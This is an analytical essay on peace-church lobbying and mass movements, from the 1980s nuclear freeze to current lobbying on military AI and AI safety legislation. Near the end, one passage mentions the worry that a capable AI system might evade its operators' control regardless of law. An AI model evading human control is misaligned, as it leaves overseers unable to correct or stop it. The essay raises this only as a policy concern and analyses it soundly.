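In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, gave a ten-minute speech to about 600 activists at a national conference. She later described it in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Randall Forsberg* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1987). Peace groups were asking for everything from cancelling one weapon to total disarmament, and she thought this confused people. She urged them to unite behind one demand between those extremes that would bind both the United States and the Soviet Union. AFSC and several allies were already campaigning for an American moratorium on nuclear weapons production. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both countries to stop.

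In April 1980 AFSC, two other religious peace groups and Forsberg's institute published her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". They asked 40 or 50 national organizations to reprint it or send it to their local chapters, and several hundred thousand copies had gone out by the end of the year. The freeze first spread through the mailing lists of established groups, although it later looked like a spontaneous uprising.

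AFSC's staff in New England had doubts about the Call because it would not abolish a single weapon. In an online history by AFSC, one of them recalls a "deep and soul-searching discussion" before they decided it was an important first step. AFSC had also wanted the United States to stop on its own, so backing the Call meant giving up part of its position to gain supporters.

Frances Crowe, who ran AFSC's work in western Massachusetts, worked with Randy Kehler, a Quaker who had spent 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft. With other activists, they collected more than 12,000 signatures to put the freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. According to Wittner, it won in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* says it won in 30 of the 33 communities there that chose Ronald Reagan for president on the same day. If both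 counts are right, the three towns that rejected the freeze all voted for Reagan, and most of his voters in the area either supported it or didn't oppose it strongly enough to defeat it.

Vermont came next. Its towns hold yearly meetings where residents vote on local business, and activists can add other questions to the agenda by collecting signatures. David McCauley, AFSC's coordinator in the state, promised colleagues that 15 towns would endorse the freeze in 1981 and 175 in 1982. By AFSC's count, 17 did in the first year and 177 in the second. Wittner gives a lower figure for 1982, 159 out of 180 meetings, or 88 percent. Either figure would be impressive for a small staff. AFSC also counts 330 town meetings across New England and says its own coordinators led most of the organizing.

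AFSC's claim to have "lit the fire" under the freeze is fair for Vermont but less so for Massachusetts. Maar dates the start of Kehler's campaign to January 1980, three months before the Call appeared, and says Kehler got the idea from a freeze amendment that Senator Mark Hatfield had offered during the debate on an earlier arms treaty. Sojourners' *Christians Ended the Arms Race Once; Let’s Do It Again*, by participants in the movement, says the idea reached Kehler through Jim Wallis, the editor of a Christian magazine whose managing editor had worked for Hatfield. If so, a senator's proposal that never came to a vote helped start a mass movement. AFSC's history also says Congress took up the freeze partly in response to Mikhail Gorbachev's calls for disarmament, but Gorbachev didn't come to power until three years later.

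### What Congress did with the freeze

The freeze campaign deliberately stayed away from Washington at first. Its leaders asked supporters to approach their own members of Congress once they had enough local support. By January 1982 this had produced about 20 sponsors in the House and three in the Senate, and the national news media had hardly covered the campaign. Then Senator Edward Kennedy and Representative Ed Markey decided to introduce a freeze resolution. Forsberg recalled that their staffs signed up about 150 representatives and 20 senators in two weeks. The press conference that followed brought the movement into the national news.

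On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York for a nuclear freeze, the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. The campaign also collected more than 2.3 million signatures. Wisconsin approved the freeze in a September referendum. Nine more states voted in November, and all but Arizona approved it. About 18 million people voted on the freeze that year, and 60 percent were in favour.

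Support for the freeze was wide but may not have been deep. It averaged 72 percent in national polls in 1983, about the same as in 1982. But in California, where the Reagan administration and its allies campaigned hard against it, the freeze won by only 52 to 48 percent. The state's pro-freeze campaign had collected over 750,000 names and spent about $2 million on advertising. One activist complained afterwards that the money had done nothing to build local networks that could produce a hundred letters to a congressman at short notice.

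The House narrowly defeated a freeze resolution in August 1982. In May 1983 it passed a revised, nonbinding version that left the US and Soviet governments to decide "when and how" to freeze. Within weeks the House also voted to fund the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. Forsberg said this "just tore up the freeze movement", because many members had voted for both. The Republican-controlled Senate rejected the freeze that November.

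Maar, who worked from Reagan White House papers, argues that the freeze's popularity hurt it, because politicians adopted its language to win elections and then weakened the resolution. James Cicconi, a Reagan aide, also argued in a memo that the administration had to adopt "freeze language" if it wanted to co-opt any significant part of the movement. Then in March 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, which let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but their candidate, Walter Mondale, didn't make it a major issue and lost heavily.

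Maar's evidence that the White House wanted to absorb the movement is strong, but it's less clear that a tougher resolution would have done better. A binding freeze would have had to pass a Republican Senate and then get either Reagan's signature or enough votes to override his veto. The sponsors probably weakened the resolution because they had enough votes to pass a statement but not a law.

Historians also disagree on whether the movement changed Reagan. In April 1982, soon after the resolution appeared in Congress, Reagan began saying that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Wittner credits public pressure for this and for Reagan's later willingness to negotiate. He cites Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, who said the White House feared for its weapons programme and for the 1984 election. David Gergen, the communications director, told Jeffrey Knopf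 for a 1998 book on protest and arms control that many colleagues saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Other scholars stress Reagan's own dislike of nuclear weapons. The movement very likely changed what Reagan said, but its contribution to the big treaties is hard to judge because they came only after Gorbachev took office.

### Research on protest

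The effects of protest are even harder to measure than the effects of lobbying. Researchers can ask a lobbyist to visit randomly chosen legislators, but they can't randomly assign where or when a mass movement happens. Big protests tend to happen when opinion is already changing, so a policy change that follows may have the same cause as the protest.

In *The War at Home*, McAdam and Su compared antiwar protests reported in the New York Times with votes in Congress on the Vietnam War between 1965 and 1973. Large demonstrations seemed to make Congress vote on the war more often but made a pro-peace result less likely. Protests with violence by demonstrators or property damage were associated with fewer votes but a higher chance of a pro-peace result. McAdam and Su call their results "somewhat mixed". Large demonstrations may have pushed Congress into voting before the antiwar side had a majority,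 which could explain the first result. But the war itself was also driving both protests and votes, and a comparison over time can't fully separate its effect from that of the protests.

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain to estimate the effects of protests. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies in more than 500 places. Fewer people go to a rally in the rain. Once the study allowed for how often each area gets rain in April, the weather that day was close to random, so comparing rainy places with dry ones (those with less than a tenth of an inch of rain) worked somewhat like an experiment.

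| Outcome | Dry places compared with rainy ones |
|---|---|
| Local Tea Party organizers, 2010 | 13% more |
| Attendance at the next year's rallies | About double |
| Strong support for the Tea Party, late 2010 | 6 percentage points higher |
| Republican votes for the House, 2010 | 7% more |
| Democratic incumbents retiring | 9 percentage points more likely |
| Conservative votes by House members, 2010 | About one more out of 24 |

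The effects did not fade over 18 months. Madestam and colleagues think this is because people who came together at the rallies then formed local groups, raised money and recruited their neighbours. They estimate that each extra protester produced about 12 extra Republican votes. But their national estimate, 3.2 to 5.8 million votes from 440,000 to 810,000 protesters, works out at only about seven votes per protester, so the exact ratio is doubtful. They also warn that results from comparing rainy and dry places may not scale up to a whole country.

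More recent work is less encouraging. In *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, Gethin and Pons (2024) studied 14 waves of protest between 2017 and 2022. They looked for changes in opinion, voting and legislation after each wave began, and compared places with many protests to places with few. Only the protests after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 had much effect. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024), shows that tweets and internet searches about an issue jumped when protests started but returned to normal within two weeks. The Women's March of January 2017 drew more than four million people, at least five times as many as the Tea Party rallies, but had no consistent effect on attitudes. The wave closest to the peace churches' concerns, against a possible war with Iran in January 2020, drew fewer than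 30,000 people.

The Tea Party and the Women's March may have had different effects because of what people did afterwards. The Tea Party rallies fed local groups that backed candidates in the next election. But the Women's March also inspired some local organizing, so this can't be the whole explanation. The studies also measure different things. Madestam and colleagues estimate the effect of a bigger crowd in one county compared with another, while Gethin and Pons ask mainly whether anything changed soon after a wave began.

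Gethin and Pons suggest that protest works better when it breaks rules. Duckman, Manekin and colleagues (2025), in *Race, Violence, and the Effectiveness of Protest*, likewise found that violent protests drew disapproval but also a response from policymakers. Pacifists can't act directly on a finding about violence, but they have long broken rules peacefully, for example by trespassing at the Nevada test site. Dickens (2025), in *Do Protests Work?*, reviewed only the studies with the strongest methods and was 90 percent confident that protests work in some contexts, but doubted how far the results generalize. That seems about right. A large protest can change elections and votes, but most protests probably don't. None of this research tested a campaign that, like the freeze, lasted for years and put its demand on the ballot.

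### Putting an issue on the agenda

Movements are much better than lobbies at getting the public to think about a subject. Before 1982 most Americans had never heard of a nuclear freeze, and by that autumn about a third of the electorate could vote on one. SANE and Women Strike for Peace had earlier drawn public attention to fallout. FCNL's best claim to having done this is the 1966 congressional hearings on China. A lobby can sometimes get a committee to consider a question, but none of the church offices has brought one to national attention on its own.

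If Gethin and Pons are right, a single march holds attention for only two weeks. The freeze campaign addressed this by giving people a series of local tasks, first a petition, then a town meeting, then a referendum. Each produced a result that newspapers could report. Even so, the national press ignored this work for two years, until Kennedy and Markey took up the cause, so the movement needed allies in Congress before most of the public heard of it.

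### Moving votes

The nuclear freeze movement had an advantage in changing votes because it could call on more constituents. In experiments in state legislatures, calls and emails from constituents changed more votes than visits from lobbyists did. Forsberg estimated that 20,000 to 30,000 people worked as activists for the freeze, while FCNL's Advocacy Teams had about 1,500 members in 2021.

The House rejected the freeze in 1982 and approved it nine months later, and Forsberg credits the referenda and the congressional elections in between. These surely helped, but the country was in a deep recession in November 1982 and the Democrats gained 26 House seats, which would have made the House friendlier to the freeze even without the activists' work. The movement may also have won less than the freeze vote suggests, because members could please its supporters by voting for a non-binding resolution,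 and many then voted for the MX missile.

Lobbies have done best when they needed only a few votes from members who were already sympathetic, as in the 2015 filibuster that protected the Iran nuclear agreement. A mass movement might have added little there. But a lobby can't easily create a majority. As far as anyone can show, the freeze campaign and SANE did far more than the church offices to build the House majority for limits on nuclear testing.

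The B-1 bomber campaign combined nationwide demonstrations with lobbying in the House, where the cancellation survived by three votes. The cancellation may come closer than any other result in this history to having needed both demonstrations and lobbying.

### Writing the text

A mass movement needs lobbyists to negotiate the wording of legislation. The nuclear freeze campaign had few people in the Capitol to stop the House from weakening its resolution until it committed nobody to anything. The campaign's leaders had good reason to build local support first, but this left the drafting to politicians who had other aims.

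Small differences in wording can matter a great deal, as they did in the 1940 conscription law and the 1992 nuclear testing moratorium. The church lobbies can claim some credit for the wording of the conscription law, but there is no evidence that they contributed to the wording of the moratorium, which required technical expertise that most church lobbyists don't have.

A lobby's skill at drafting also helps little when there is no bill to work on. FCNL has known for decades exactly what it wants Congress to do about the military budget, but Congress has not sought its advice.

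### Defending what has been won

The Iraq war repeal is the clearest case for a permanent office. A mass movement would have struggled to organise marches over a provision that negotiators had dropped from a defence bill, but FCNL and its allies kept lobbying for the repeal until it became law.

Movements tend to stop when they get part of what they want, as the campaign against testing did after the 1963 treaty. Freeze activists never had a law to defend, only a resolution that its supporters could drop without consequence.

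The lobbies have not been very good at defending gains either, as the return of the B-1 and the loss of the Iran agreement showed. A permanent office can notice that a gain is in danger, but if the threat comes from the White House, the office needs more public pressure than it can produce by itself.

### Surviving public indifference

The largest advantage lobbies have over mass movements is that they last longer. FCNL and the Mennonite office have each lasted more than half a century. Maar quotes the British historian and antinuclear campaigner E. P. Thompson, who thought that most social movements last only about six years. The first campaign against testing lasted from 1957 to 1963. The freeze campaign began in 1980, but press coverage of it dropped sharply after 1983, and it merged with SANE in 1987. Robert Kleidman's *Organizing for Peace* (1993) compares these two campaigns with a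 third, for American neutrality before the Second World War, which didn't last long either.

Forsberg disputed that the freeze had vanished. Before it began, the country had a few hundred local peace groups, most of them pacifist. Her institute's directory listed 5,000 groups in 1986, and she expected the 1988 edition to list more than 7,000. She said the groups had stopped marching but were teaching in schools, meeting in churches and talking to members of Congress. Madestam and colleagues later found the same process in the Tea Party, where rallies left organizations behind. However, the directory doesn't show how many people took part in the groups it listed.

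Whatever remains of that network hasn't been enough to start another mass campaign. In July 2025 the Arms Control Association and the peace lobby Win Without War launched an "Appeal to Halt and Reverse the Arms Race", modelled on the freeze, and Markey introduced a resolution in the Senate. Sojourners, which has endorsed the appeal, concedes that "citizen participation is less than what is needed for political impact". Many of the people who might have joined are occupied with climate change and threats to democracy. The appeal has a simple demand, experienced sponsors and a frightening arms race to point to, much as Forsberg did in 1980, but these are evidently not enough to create a mass movement.

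A lobby that must last for decades has to keep its donors happy and avoid quarrels among its supporters. It can also go on for years without achieving much, because bequests arrive whether or not Congress listens, while a movement that achieves nothing usually loses its members.

### Whether lobbies only harvest what movements create

On one view, the church lobbies in Washington merely take advantage of changes in opinion that others have produced. Both halts in nuclear testing are evidence for this view, since mass movements had built much of the support for them. Without a movement behind them, the lobbies have had little effect on the size of the military budget.

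But several of the lobbies' better results had no mass movement behind them. In 1940 most Americans did not care how the draft law defined an objector. The Iran agreement and the Iraq repeal had organized supporters, but nothing like the crowds of 1982. In these cases the lobbies needed only a third of Congress, or asked for something few members strongly opposed. So a lobby can win without a mass movement if its request is modest enough.

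The freeze movement also harvested the work of a few small institutions, in the sense that it grew from organizations that had kept going through the quiet years after Vietnam. AFSC paid Crowe and McCauley to work on peace before there was a movement for them to organize, and the Call spread through older groups' newsletters. But this supports AFSC's kind of work more than FCNL's, and Wittner's history of the freeze mentions AFSC but not FCNL.

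### Whether movements fade without lobbies

Brookings' *Protest changes policy when communities stay organized* (2026) argues that mobilization changes policy only when people sustain it through organizations and combine it with legislative advocacy. The article is commentary and does not test this claim, but the claim fits the nuclear freeze campaign quite well, since the campaign had little presence in Washington when Congress began to rewrite the freeze proposal.

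It's harder to show that better lobbying would have kept the movement alive. By 1984 the freeze had a political arm, Freeze Voter '84, and allies such as SANE, which had been lobbying since the 1950s, but it still faded, for reasons lobbyists could do nothing about. Reagan had changed his tone, SDI had given worried people something else to hope for, and the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made an agreement with Moscow harder to win support for.

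Movements fade with or without lobbies, but permanent organizations can preserve part of what they leave behind. SANE and the freeze campaign could still run a large petition drive against nuclear testing in 1985. The 1992 testing moratorium came long after the great marches had ended, but it adopted a narrower form of the same demand.

### Presidents and events

The third view is that neither form matters much compared with who is president and what happens abroad. The case for it is strong, since the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet collapse all probably helped produce results the peace lobbies wanted. Forsberg herself came close to this view in 1987, when she said it was almost beyond Congress's power to change nuclear policy "over the head of the President".

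Even the freeze owed some of its growth to Reagan, whose officials talked loosely about surviving a nuclear war. Forsberg insisted that it would have happened under Jimmy Carter too. It did begin under Carter, but it didn't become a mass movement until Reagan's officials had been frightening people for a year.

Events alone don't determine what a government does next, though. In 1992 George H. W. Bush would have passed up the opportunity to stop nuclear testing if legislators hadn't had a proposal ready. When New START expired in February 2026, that might also have led to new limits, but no movement was strong enough to demand them and the government had other plans.

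Presidents and events probably explain more of the timing and size of the results than lobbies and movements together do. The campaigns can still be worthwhile, because nobody can predict when a political opening will come, and an organization that waits for one before starting work will usually be too late. But a simple comparison of effort with results would be misleading, because the same campaign could have failed in 1982 and succeeded ten years later.

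### Why nobody can calculate a cost per result

A donor choosing between a lobby and a movement can't tell from the available figures what each achieves per dollar. Better accounting would fix only part of the problem.

The costs are uncertain. FCNL's accounts don't show what it spends on direct lobbying, let alone on a single issue. For the freeze, there is a figure of about $2 million for advertising in California, but none for what AFSC paid its organizers to work on the freeze or for the time of tens of thousands of volunteers. The freeze looks inexpensive if the volunteers' hours are counted as free, but if they are valued at even a low wage, it may have cost more than FCNL had spent since 1943.

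The results have no common unit either. A non-binding resolution is worth less than a repeal, but it's not clear how either compares with a four-year delay to a bomber. Some results may even count against the campaign. Forsberg thought Reagan had announced SDI in response to the freeze movement. If she was right, the movement's results include a huge weapons programme that its members opposed.

The largest difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the lobby. If FCNL spent $2 million (an invented figure) on the Iraq repeal over ten years and raised the chance of repeal by 20 percentage points, it paid the equivalent of $10 million per repeal. If it raised the chance by one point, it paid $200 million. The record is compatible with either number. Several other groups also claim credit for the repeal, so it would be easy to count it five times.

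Experiments don't solve this. Madestam and colleagues can estimate how many votes came from an additional protester, but a vote for a candidate isn't a change in policy, and the Tea Party had a major political party to work through. The selection of cases is also biased. Researchers choose large protests, and successful lobbies publish lists of their achievements, while a campaign that collapsed after six months leaves little to count. *Protest movements how effective are they*, a critique of one group's research on protest, adds that some useless interventions will look effective by chance if researchers run enough tests, and that people surveyed about a protest may give the answer they think the researcher wants.

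Lobbies could at least narrow the range of estimates of their influence. Before each vote, an office could record how it expected each undecided member to vote, whom it contacted and what else might change members' minds. Researchers could later compare the members it contacted with similar members it didn't. This method would be of little help in estimating a movement's influence, because a movement's main effect may be on what legislators consider possible ten years later.

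## Peace church lobbying on military AI

FCNL has lobbied Congress about AI in weapons since at least 2024, mainly through the annual defence bill. That year it lobbied to keep a person in charge of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, a position the Pentagon shares. It now also wants Congress to ban autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon is trying to deploy faster.

### Keeping a person in the nuclear decision

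In 2023 U.S. Senator Ed Markey, who had sponsored the nuclear freeze resolution, and three House members from both parties introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have denied federal money to any autonomous system "not subject to meaningful human control" that launched a nuclear weapon or chose targets for a launch.

The House returned to the subject the next year in section 1627 of its defence bill for fiscal 2025. FCNL supported the section and described it as a ban on using federal funds for such launches, which fits the 2023 bill but not section 1627. In the committee's version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 8070* (2024), the section is a single sentence that makes it US policy to keep a human "in the loop" at every important step in informing and carrying out the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It doesn't mention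 money. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Final Summary* (2024) also describes the section as a declaration of policy. FCNL's mistake is small, but congressional offices rely on lobbyists to describe a text accurately.

*SA 3035* (Markey, Sanders and colleagues, 2024) would have added the same sentence to the Senate's bill, but the Senate's version had no such provision. Negotiators then rewrote the House section as section 1638, which became law that December.

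| Text | Legal effect | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Bill of 2023 | Would have barred funding | Autonomous launch of nuclear weapons and autonomous choice of their targets |
| Section 1627 | Would have stated a policy | Every critical step in informing and carrying out the president's decision |
| Section 1638 | States a policy | Carrying out the president's decision, confirming that orders are genuine, and the working of the weapons |

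The most important loss was the word "informing". A warning system might report incoming missiles, and software might then work out where they will land and recommend a response, all within a few minutes. Section 1627 called for people to be involved in every critical step of this process. The U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* states that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" in executing the president's decision, but it does not require people to have checked the advice behind that decision. The section begins by recommending AI for early warning networks and military planning, though it adds that "particular care must be taken".

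FCNL worried mostly about this earlier stage. It warned that AI might mistake a threat meant to deter for the start of an attack, and that ready-made options might weaken a president's sense of responsibility. The new wording therefore did not cover much of the danger FCNL had described. FCNL still called it a positive step, which is reasonable, since the Senate had offered nothing.

So far the change has probably made little practical difference. The Biden administration had already promised in 2022, in almost the same words as section 1627, to keep a human in the loop. The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, including the part about informing the president, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. But a president can withdraw the promise without asking Congress. Section 1627 would have made withdrawing it more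 awkward, but a president could still have got around the section because it set no penalty and withheld no money.

FCNL has little claim to credit for section 1638. Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* says that the AI policy group helped develop key parts of the section and led the coalition supporting it. It thanks Markey and two House members but doesn't name FCNL, which may have been one of the unnamed "civil society organizations" in the coalition. Encode has an interest in claiming credit, but it does at least say which committees it worked with.

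### What "meaningful human control" asks for

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't clearly define that phrase. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a stricter standard. Lieu (2023), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–10*, defined meaningful human control for nuclear weapons as human control over the selection and engagement of targets, and over the time, place and manner of use.

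Suppose a commander sends a drone to destroy any tank it finds in a certain valley during the next hour. The commander has used judgment about the place, the time and the kind of target, so the Pentagon could argue the drone complies with its directive. But nobody has chosen the particular tank, so the drone would fail a test like Lieu's.

Russia rejects the phrase "meaningful human control" because international law has no clear definition of it. Russia's motives may be self-serving, but the term is difficult to define. An officer who approves a computer's recommendation after five seconds is formally in control, and it's hard to write a law that says how many seconds would be enough. Some defences also have to react faster than anyone can approve a shot. A bipartisan House bill on human oversight of AI weapons exempts missile defence, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human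 oversight of AI weapons* (2026).

### What FCNL is asking for now

On 10 November 2026 FCNL announced that it was increasing its work against the Pentagon's growing use of AI, especially in targeting and the control of weapons. FCNL's *Challenging the Pentagon's Push for Weaponized AI* (2026), by Allen Hester, reports that the group has joined Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that wants laws and norms to guarantee meaningful human control over the use of force. FCNL's website still has no heading for AI in its main issues menu and lists the statement under nuclear weapons.

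Hester begins with the American strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February, which killed at least 168 people. Early reports suggested that overreliance on AI might be partly to blame, and the official investigation was still going on. The strike is a strong reason to worry about military AI but a weaker argument for banning autonomous weapons. If a person approved the target based on bad information from a computer, requiring human approval for every strike would not have prevented the attack. Congress would also need to regulate software that recommends targets.

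FCNL's requests to Congress are more specific than the statement. In its recommendations for the fiscal 2027 NDAA, FCNL asks Congress to prohibit the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions and domestic surveillance, and the development or deployment of autonomous weapons. It also opposes further expansion of military AI without clear legal limits and strong congressional oversight. AI is one of ten subjects in the recommendations, which also cover missile defence, cluster munitions and the draft.

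The request on autonomous weapons goes further than requiring human control. Taken literally, it would stop the Pentagon from developing them. Such a ban is consistent with pacifism, but few members of Congress are likely to support it. FCNL could ask for the ban and still back a weaker rule, as it did with section 1638.

### The defence bill for 2027

The NDAA has become an important vehicle for AI legislation. The fiscal 2026 act contained nearly two dozen provisions on AI, though many were meant to speed up its adoption (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*).

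Five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security called the bills one of the first serious efforts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put rules on it into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The rules would require that operators be able to supervise an autonomous weapon, intervene and take manual control. The military would also have to keep records of how the weapon selected its targets, and collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

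| FCNL's request | The Senate committee's text |
|---|---|
| No AI in nuclear launch decisions | Bans AI from any decision to start a launch or detonation, but not from nuclear targeting |
| No AI in domestic surveillance | Bars its use to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States |
| No autonomous weapons | Allows them if people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" |

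The committee's text on nuclear launch is much stronger than section 1638 because it includes a prohibition. It still wouldn't require people to check the information that reaches the president, which section 1627 would have required. The committee also left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on AI in nuclear targeting. The description of the surveillance ban comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). According to Arms Control Today, the ban is less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

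FCNL and the committee want nearly opposite things on autonomous weapons. The committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's plans for these weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and proposed a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. Its safeguards would make the weapons easier to supervise and would probably make Congress more willing to accept them.

As with the Iraq repeal, FCNL wants changes to a bill it otherwise opposes. It is asking Congress to add the safeguards and to reject the bill's $1.15 trillion budget. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona got language into the bill that commanders keep "ultimate human responsibility", then voted against the bill in committee, partly because of its cost. The committee approved it by 18 to 9, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported.

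The House bill would instead make the Pentagon update its policy on autonomous weapons. It would also require guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. If the reports about Minab are right, these guidelines may be more relevant to that kind of mistake than a ban on fully autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon would write them itself.

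Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate's had only cleared committee. The two chambers still had to agree on a final text. In 2024, Section 1627 had been in only one chamber's bill, and the negotiators weakened it. The same could easily happen to the Senate's stricter rules, so FCNL's most useful work may be to persuade the negotiators to keep them.

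### The case for speed

The administration wants fewer restrictions on military AI. On 5 June 2026 President Trump told the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI and to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since announced an Autonomous Warfare Command and, according to FCNL, describes speed as the priority. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in late October that Hegseth was speeding up the adoption of drones and AI while Congress considered safeguards.

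The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) calls the language of the House's section imprecise and says that the required measurements, such as the degree of "human involvement", would be hard to define. It also argues that the section would create bureaucracy and delay new weapons "that will save American lives". The White House "opposes" the section but "strongly opposes" several others in the same bill, so there may be room to bargain.

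The argument for speed is that if an enemy's drones can find and attack targets in seconds, soldiers who must wait for approval may die. If the enemy jams a drone's radio link, its operator can't approve an attack at all. FCNL replies that racing China to build autonomous weapons is itself dangerous, but a legislator who thinks the race has already begun may take this as a reason to hurry.

The objection about measurement is weaker, because the Senate committee's text shows that Congress can require a way to stop a weapon, or a record of why it selected a target, without measuring human involvement. These requirements would still take time and money, and the committee would give much of the testing to a Pentagon office whose budget the administration wants to cut by two thirds.

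### Other groups working on the bill

In June the heads of three AI policy groups asked the Armed Services committees to guarantee that people make the final decision to use lethal force. One of them, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, had been the Army's general counsel, and another, Mark Beall, had directed AI policy at the Pentagon. Their letter cited Vice President J.D. Vance, who had called for humans to keep making life-and-death decisions (Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026)). A Republican office would probably find Vance and two former defence officials more persuasive than a Quaker lobbyist.

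These groups want something different from FCNL, even when they support the same clause. In May, Carson's organization complained that the House's draft did too little to modernize the military with AI, Rocco reported in *NDAA AI Provisions Fall Short of Building an AI-Forward War Department*. The alliance resembles the one between libertarians and pacifists behind the Iraq repeal, who agreed on a single change to the law. MPower Action Fund is closer to FCNL's position, and its *Tell Congress* invites the public to write to legislators in favour of a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

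In April, 20 religious leaders also urged the committees to set enforceable limits and argued that a decision to kill "must never be delegated to a machine". Americans for Responsible Innovation publicized their letter in *Faith Leaders Urge Congress to Establish Guardrails on AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco), but the announcement doesn't name the signers, so it isn't evidence that the peace churches were involved. It also cites the group's own poll, in which 75 percent of Americans wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions to use lethal force. The alternative was to leave these decisions entirely to AI, which hardly anyone proposes, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill.

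### Weapons rather than runaway AI

FCNL's requests for the defence bill cover nuclear weapons, surveillance and autonomous weapons. None of them deals with the possibility that a company could lose control of an advanced civilian AI system it had built. A defence bill would be an odd place to raise that, so the omission doesn't show that FCNL would oppose limits on civilian AI. FCNL has had a general policy on AI since 2025, but its November statement is also about the Pentagon. AFSC, the Mennonites, the Brethren and the Quaker offices that work with the United Nations and European institutions set their positions separately from FCNL.

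Both concerns are about control, but they overlap only in part. A law requiring meaningful human control forbids a commander to hand a decision to a machine, on the assumption that the commander is able to keep it. People who worry about losing control of advanced AI doubt that assumption, because a capable enough system might evade its operators' control whatever the law required. The Senate committee's rules on manual control and on reporting unintended behaviour would help somewhat with both dangers, but only in military systems.

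## Whether AI safety could have a lobby of this kind

The AI equivalent of FCNL would be a permanent office in Washington that lobbied to keep advanced AI under human control. It would have a secure income, a moral position that lasted from one Congress to the next, and committed members who decided what it lobbied for. Neither the office nor its staff would take money from AI companies or own shares in them. Several groups already lobby on AI safety, and one related group has raised far more money than FCNL, but none of the best-known groups seems to have all of these features.

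### Who lobbies on AI safety now

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was founded in 2023 and looks most like an ordinary Washington lobby. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former congressman, and ProPublica's *Lobbying by AMERICANS FOR RESPONSIBLE INNOVATION* lists a former chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar among its lobbyists. In its October disclosure, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) reported spending $230,000 on in-house lobbying for the quarter. It has also hired an outside firm, Neil Hill Global Strategies.

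Other groups are smaller. The Center for AI Policy had three in-house lobbyists and spent $74,165 in the second quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. The American Security Fund, which works on AI safety and biosecurity, paid an outside firm $30,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The firm's disclosure (Allegiance Strategies, 2026) listed several bills from 2023 that had expired in January 2025, so such lists are a poor guide to what lobbyists did.

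The Alliance for Secure AI Action named three lobbyists in a *Lobbying Report* its head signed in January 2026. Another *Lobbying Report*, which Jeffrey Starr signed that July, lists seven. They include two former Republican congressmen, Chris Stewart and Drew Ferguson, and apparently a former aide to Barbara Lee, FCNL's main House ally on the Iraq repeal. The seven lobbied on the risk from "uncontrolled superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and nobody can control. They also lobbied on both versions of the NDAA and on funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. AI safety lobbyists have evidently learned to use the annual bills, as FCNL does.

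The groups also work together. On 16 September 2026, ARI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, wrote to Senate leaders with Common Cause, Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others. In the letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent testing, and freedom for states to pass stronger laws.

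ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The group relies heavily on private briefings. In *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, Ishual (2026), who heads its Canadian work, reports giving more than 200 briefings since July 2025 to over 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of the Canadian parliament. More than 40 parliamentarians now publicly support the group's statement. Some of them may have agreed with it already, and signing a statement is much less politically risky than voting for a ban. But one well-prepared person could evidently get the meetings, much as Gene Boardman did for FCNL in the 1960s.

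Religious groups have mostly taken part by signing statements. The Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with unions, ControlAI and the campaign group Pause AI. FCNL does more, with its own lobbyists and an AI policy, but it concentrates on weapons.

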